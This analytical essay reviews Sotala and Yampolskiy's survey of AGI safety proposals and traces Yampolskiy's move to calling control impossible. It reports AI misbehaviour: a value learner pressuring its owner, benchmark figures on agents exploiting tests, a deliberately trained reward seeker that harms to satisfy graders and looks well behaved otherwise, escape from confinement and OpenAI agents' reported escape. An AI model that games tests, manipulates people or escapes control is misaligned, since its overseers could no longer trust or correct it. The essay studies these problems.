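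However, *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would hold *in that future*. Suppose the AGI can pressure the owner into saying "delete them" whatever the owner wants, that doing so lowers utility by 1, and that the AGI's updating rule treats the answer as sincere. It would then score this plan at $10 - 1 = 9$, higher than the 8.2 for asking honestly. But deleting the files without pressuring the owner would be better under both utility functions (10 instead of 9, or −50 instead of −51).

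*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that this can happen whenever the learning process is "riggable", which roughly means that the agent can push it toward a convenient answer. Asking an honest question leaves the AGI's estimate at 70% on average, while the pressure reliably moves it to 100%. A value learner therefore needs a sound rule for what counts as evidence as well as a good list of candidates.

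Another of Sotala and Yampolskiy's objections is that people may not have utility functions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that no set of numbers can represent. They also point out that people's desires change, and that people have desires about their desires, like the addict who wants a drug but wishes not to want it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that a utility function represents how much we value an outcome but not why.

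Yudkowsky's answer is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). The AGI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would do so only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. On one reading, this would require modeling everyone on Earth and how their values would develop as they influenced one another. Even if an AGI eventually had enough computing power for that, it would have to behave safely until then. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate values, with no objective reason to prefer one.

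Goertzel and Pitt propose that people and AGIs work out together which values to adopt. This needs less computation, but it would fail in a hard takeoff, and anyone who stood to lose could block a plan that required complete agreement.

Despite all this, Sotala and Yampolskiy consider value learning the only top-down approach that properly accounts for the complexity of value, and they rank it among the most important things to work on. They seem right about the goal, but progress has been modest. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the problem into learning what each value means and learning how a particular agent weighs the values against one another. It works within one application domain at a time, a much narrower task than extrapolating the wishes of humanity.

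### Rewarding good behavior

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards for some and learns to take those that bring the most reward. People could try to teach an AGI ethics this way. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the agent's real goal would be the reward, so it would stay safe only as long as people could prevent it from getting the reward in other ways. Good behavior in tests also wouldn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

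The survey's best example comes from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 proposed machines that would learn to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as their own reward. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He also cited the plan as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular algorithm.

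Six years later Hibbard withdrew the idea, though he still rejected the argument about smiling faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he acknowledged that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. This error looks more like a philosophical failure, since the AI would be doing exactly what he had asked.

Hall hoped that evolutionary competition among AGIs would favor honesty and long planning horizons. But cooperation is most beneficial between equals, and AGIs that no longer needed us might cooperate with each other in ways that harm us. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that pure bottom-up methods such as evolution and reward give only "a very crude degree of control" over an AGI's goals, and that none of them seems workable.

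Developers now rely heavily on one of the methods the survey rejected. They train a model to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then refine it, partly by rewarding good answers and successful work. Improvements increasingly come from this "post-training" stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. The resulting systems are useful and mostly do what people ask, so "unworkable" was too strong a word for today's AI.

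"Crude" was about right, though. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts in which AI agents had passed a test, looking for evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test instead of doing the task. The table gives the share of passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, that showed such evidence.

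| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The steep rise and the fall together suggest that cheating can grow with capability but doesn't have to. Luo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the test setups differed. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that could be exploited, but that explains only a small part of the drop. On the 36 tasks that both Anthropic models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Another test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), found rates from 0% to 13.9% across mostly older models.

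Low rates on such tests don't show what goals a model has learned. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger deliberately trained a model on tasks where it could get rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model would do serious harm to satisfy a grader. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, and ordinary evaluations would hardly have revealed the problem. This is close to what the survey warned about, although the researchers had left in flaws that developers normally try to remove.

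The survey's reinforcement learner always has the explicit goal of maximizing its reward, whereas trained networks like these may have picked up a mixture of habits and aims, only some of which concern reward. So far, the usual problem has been that people reward the wrong thing. The survey's worse case, in which an AGI takes control of its reward and people can't stop it, has not been tested.

### Human-like AGI and the AGI Nanny

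An AGI built like a human mind might learn values the way people do. Some proposals use neural networks, which can learn patterns too complex to write down as rules, while others are based on theories of human memory or attention. But nobody knows how human-like the AGI would need to be, and humans themselves often abuse power. Less human-like designs might also be easier to improve and outcompete human-like ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the approach has some promise, depending on how fragile human values are, but consider it less safe than value learning done well.

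Today's language models are a partial test of the survey's concern that an AGI would misunderstand human concepts. They learn from human writing without sharing the structure of the brain, and they seem to pick up many of these concepts. But the same writing also contains human faults, and Bengio and colleagues worry that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could make an AI with superhuman abilities a serious danger.

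Goertzel's proposed "AGI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than humans and would watch the world for dangers, including more advanced AGIs. It would hold power only for a set time, while people worked out how to build something better. Sotala and Yampolskiy say it "seems to have promise" but may not be possible. Their doubt is well founded, because a machine with that much power would need precisely specified goals, and defining these might be no easier than for any other AGI.

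### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. If a small change in an AGI's values could be disastrous, the AGI should prove that each change to its own code preserves its goals before making the change. The Gödel machine, a somewhat similar theoretical design, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals.

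A proof about a system holds only if the system matches the proof's assumptions. Cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers then broke the implementations, which didn't match the assumptions. Proving that an AGI will keep respecting human values is much harder, because someone first has to express those values formally. Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that such a proof might be impossible, but they think people should at least attempt one, since they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

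Bengio and colleagues seek a related guarantee. They call the Scientist AI "safe by design" partly because its training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. This mathematical claim is about the ideal system, which any real one would only approximate. They also say it appears impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case, which is much the same obstacle the survey identified. Aiming for honest probabilities avoids part of that obstacle, so it may be more realistic than trying to prove that an AGI has good values.

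The survey also assumed that an AGI's goals would be somewhere in its code, where a proof could refer to them. But a neural network consists of a huge number of learned numbers, and no particular line specifies its goals. Verification still seems worth attempting, perhaps first for the ordinary software that controls what a model may access, but the most important proof, about the model's goals, now looks further away than it did in 2013.

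### Motivational weaknesses

Some design features make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. One is a high discount rate, which makes distant rewards count for little. If an AGI valued each day's reward at half that of the day before, a reward 30 days away would be worth about a billionth as much as the same reward today ($0.5^{30} \approx 10^{-9}$). The AGI would then have little reason to plan a takeover that took months.

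Shulman suggested giving an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it gets 99% of its maximum reward by cooperating, and nothing if it rebels and fails. Rebelling would be worthwhile only if it was more than 99% sure of success. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that such an AGI might still deceive people to keep receiving the reward. Other proposals would make an AGI indifferent to being switched off or require it to consult people before improving itself.

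Sotala and Yampolskiy think such weaknesses may be useful and are worth studying, but that developers shouldn't rely on them alone, especially with superintelligent AGIs. An arms race would also tempt developers to remove them. Bengio and colleagues still list short planning horizons, narrow expertise and a limited range of actions among the ways to make agents safer. The survey's objection applies to the short horizons, since an AGI can reach a long-term goal through a series of short-term ones.

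## What the survey shows about Yampolskiy's view of tractability

Sotala and Yampolskiy never say how likely they think people are to solve the problem. They come closest in their final ranking, which separates measures that could help in the medium term from designs that might eventually make it safe to let AGIs act freely.

| Proposal | Stage | What Sotala and Yampolskiy expect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Medium term | Could reduce the risk somewhat, but practical hurdles might make it infeasible |
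| Human enhancement | Medium term | Might buy time, though AGIs would probably outpace uploads in the end |
| Confinement | Medium term | Useful with AGIs of limited intelligence |
| Oracle AI | Medium term | Could help a careful team |
| Motivational weaknesses | Medium term | Could make confinement and oracles work better |
| Value learning | Long term | The most reliable approach, if it can be made to work |
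| Human-like architectures | Long term | Less reliable, but possibly easier to build |

Formal verification would be a tool for either long-term design. Above all, Sotala and Yampolskiy agree with those who want to fund research into safe AGI "as the primary solution".

### How optimistic the ranking is

Almost everything in the ranking is conditional. The long-term favorite, an AGI that works out what people would want on reflection, "may prove intractable or impossible to properly formalize". Verifying that an AGI will keep its values "might even prove impossible". The medium-term measures could help a careful team build a safer AGI, but none is a full solution because they wouldn't stop a careless team. Confinement could solve the general problem only if every successful AGI project used it until somebody had built safe AGIs.

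Sotala and Yampolskiy call value learning the most reliable approach "if it could be made to work". They are comparing it with the alternatives, which doesn't imply that they expect it to work.

Still, it would be odd for Sotala and Yampolskiy to recommend research as the primary solution if they thought it was bound to fail. They must have believed it had at least enough chance of success to justify the effort. We can infer less from their rejection of relinquishment, because they rejected it as unworkable, not as unnecessary.

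### Whose view it is

The passages headed "our view" state a joint view, but Sotala did most of the work, so Yampolskiy probably wrote little of them. When Sotala announced the draft, he acknowledged the Singularity Institute's influence on its point of view. The institute's influence went further than that, since the published article thanks Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process".

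"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" grew out of an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, and he co-authored it, so he presumably found its verdicts acceptable. But co-authors often accept wording they wouldn't have chosen, so the papers he wrote without Sotala are better evidence of what he thought.

### What Yampolskiy wrote on his own

The earlier paper is almost certainly Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), which reviewed many of the same proposals. The "paradox" is the fear that a superintelligent machine might lack common sense. A machine told to make everyone happy might surgically fix smiles on people's faces, or kill everyone so that nobody is left unhappy.

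Yampolskiy's verdict on safe design closely resembles the survey's. He thought that a machine with a fundamental and lasting desire to treat people well was "very likely to work if implemented correctly", but nobody knew how to build one, and some people had argued that it was impossible. He also doubted Armstrong's chain of AIs that check one another, because it replaced a very difficult problem with a harder version involving several systems.

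Yampolskiy compared confinement to prison. Some people escape even from maximum-security prisons, but prisons still make society safer, and confinement might likewise give humanity a little more time. He also noted that nobody had mathematically proved long-term confinement to be impossible.

Yampolskiy differed from the survey on two points. He was more hopeful about merging with machines, which he considered feasible and likely to work, although it might be a "Pyrrhic victory" if people lost their humanity. He was also more open about the possibility of failure. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" warns that particular approaches might be impossible, but Yampolskiy wrote that the whole problem might have no solution and that people should prepare for that.

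He nevertheless wanted a large research effort. He argued that people should explore any method with even a relatively small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, as long as it didn't create significant new dangers. That view is compatible with being quite pessimistic. He thought the search was "just beginning" and that the winning strategy might be one nobody had suggested yet.

### The challenge to prove safety

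Yampolskiy had already said what a solution should look like. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), he challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. He and Joshua Fox expanded the idea the following year in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, so this paper is a less independent check on the survey than Yampolskiy's solo work.

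The challenge is to design a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. A rule wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligent machine could probably find a way around it. The machine's goals have to favor cooperation from the start. Ideally, each generation would also prove, in a way outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade it makes are safe.

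Yampolskiy and Fox admit that this might not be solvable. More complex systems contain more errors, and a single bug could invalidate the guarantee. There is also a mathematical obstacle called Löb's theorem. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in some formal system $T$ that the action is safe, and that it wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, it needs to know that whatever $T$ proves is true. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", Löb's theorem says:

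$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

$T$ can prove that a statement is true if $T$ proves it only when $T$ can already prove the statement itself. If $T$ could do this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, and would be inconsistent. The AI therefore can't use a consistent system to justify trusting its successor this way. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation might have to rely on weaker reasoning than the last.

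The theorem rules out one way to prove that an AI is safe, but there may be others. Yampolskiy and Fox say only that it "may" make such proofs impossible. They also see an advantage in the fact that an AI with good goals would try to preserve them. They think that if people defined the goals correctly, even an extremely powerful AI would be a useful tool, like modern farming or public health systems.

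### Did he reject confinement?

In the abstract of that paper, Yampolskiy and Fox call it misguided to try to limit the harm AIs do by constraining their behavior. This seems to conflict with the survey, which recommends confinement as a first line of defense, and with a protocol Yampolskiy had published for confining an AI.

The body of the paper resolves most of the conflict. Yampolskiy and Fox reject relying on constraints once AIs are smarter than people. Until then, they accept confinement as a "stopgap measure" and describe a way to get some use out of a confined AI. Suppose a scientist has thought of two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which one to try first. The answer can be very short, which leaves little room for hidden messages, and neither cure can be a trap because a human invented both. If exactly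 one cure works and the two are equally likely, a correct answer saves a year and a half on average. After a wrong answer, the scientist still finds the cure, but three years later than with a correct one.

Yampolskiy's views on bans show a similar tension. He and Fox consider AGI research unethical without careful safety design in advance, and would let review boards impose a "partial or complete ban". Yet in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* Yampolskiy wrote that a ban "will not work", because no global government exists to pass or enforce it and a rogue scientist could always break it. The two positions are compatible if a board can usefully stop a particular project even though nobody can stop the whole field.

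Yampolskiy's early papers therefore support a cautious reading of the survey. He treated safe AGI as an open problem, had a fairly definite idea of what would count as solving it, and knew it might have no solution.

### When he changed his mind

Yampolskiy remembers being more confident than those papers suggest. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness (with Roman Yampolskiy)* (2021), he said he had started "with a lot of belief that it can be done", but the more he analyzed the problem, the more he found that every component of a possible solution was either known to be impossible or very likely impossible in practice. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realize he wasn't going to control such machines, and that he didn't know why it hadn't been obvious.

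A decade from his 2011 paper would put the change in Yampolskiy's view at about 2020, and the published record fits that date. The 2017 reprint made only minor changes to the survey, although Yampolskiy co-edited the book. By August 2020 he was arguing in *On Controllability of AI* that the control problem "is not solvable" (Yampolskiy 2020). The reprint also suggests that Sotala still broadly accepted the survey's verdicts in 2017, but it is not evidence that he later changed his mind as Yampolskiy did.

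### The argument that control is impossible

Yampolskiy published the journal version of the argument, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), two years later. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class before investing in it, and that AI safety researchers had skipped this step. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the best people can hope for is "safer AI", which he doesn't consider good enough when human survival is at stake.

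Part of Yampolskiy's argument, as he told Clearer Thinking, is that "we are either unsafe or not in control" whether an AI follows orders, decides for itself or consults people. An AI that simply follows orders is unsafe. For example, a self-driving car told to stop might stop in the middle of a highway. If an AI decided for itself what is good for people, they might like the results but would no longer be in control. An AI that consulted people could be somewhere in between, but one much smarter than they are could talk them into whatever it preferred.

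Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program is friendly. The usual reply is that developers only have to judge the programs they design. Yampolskiy answers that perhaps only a tenth of AGI projects have a safety team, so the rest are in effect producing arbitrary code. That is a fair criticism of those projects, but it doesn't show that a careful developer must fail.

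Yampolskiy's view of tractability also depends heavily on how he defines the problem. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that children can't fully understand their parents' decisions, yet good parents still look after them. Yampolskiy replied that anyone who relied on an AI in this way would have surrendered control. But the survey's goal was to preserve a few basic values, such as humanity's survival, and an AGI could do that without being under human control. Yampolskiy also objects that people's values conflict and change, so there may be nothing definite for an AGI to align with. This is a stronger objection to extrapolating everyone's wishes than to protecting values that nearly everyone shares.

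Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "impossible" is a very strong word. A claim of impossibility covers every mind that anyone could design, so one counterexample would refute it. Together, Yampolskiy's arguments make a guarantee of perfect safety look unattainable, but they don't show that every superintelligence would be disastrous.

Yampolskiy's standard for success seems to have changed less than his expectation of meeting it. In 2011 he wanted a machine that could prove its own safety. If safety requires such a proof and none is possible, the problem has no solution.

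### Near-certain doom and a permanent ban

Yampolskiy argued at book length that advanced AI can't be controlled in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), and he is now known for putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction above 99%. He told The Great Simplification that this figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". It assumes that somebody builds one, and its exact value isn't a measurement. He compares controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, because the "perpetual safety machine" could never make a single catastrophic mistake.

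The comparison depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century ($0.999^{100}$), a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. But if the risk began at 1% a year and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. Yampolskiy expects the opposite trend, with control getting harder as AI improves. If he is right about this trend, his conclusion follows, but the word "perpetual" doesn't establish it.

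His view of a ban has changed as much as his view of solvability. In 2026 he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, since "a pause is not enough", but would let people keep building narrow systems for tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. The obstacles he listed in 2012 remain, as there is still no world government and a rogue project could still break the rules. On The Great Simplification, he answers the lack of a world government by arguing that the American and Chinese governments have a selfish reason to act, because whoever builds a superintelligence will lose power to it. He also calls not building it "very easy", which is hard to reconcile with his remark that a lab that stops alone will be replaced by its competitors.

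His 2012 rule about exploring even methods with a small chance of success is a better argument for the ban. If research can't make superintelligence safe, a ban may be worth attempting even if it will probably fail.

Yampolskiy was already alarmed about the danger in 2012, when he said the chance that a superintelligence would happen to be nice to us was "very close to zero". His view of confinement has hardly changed either. He still says that it "buys you time", though he now worries that a system could be dangerous during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. He regards the escape of OpenAI's agents this year as confirmation of what he published about confinement in 2012. The escape is some evidence for that prediction, but little evidence about whether anyone could design an AGI that didn't want to escape.
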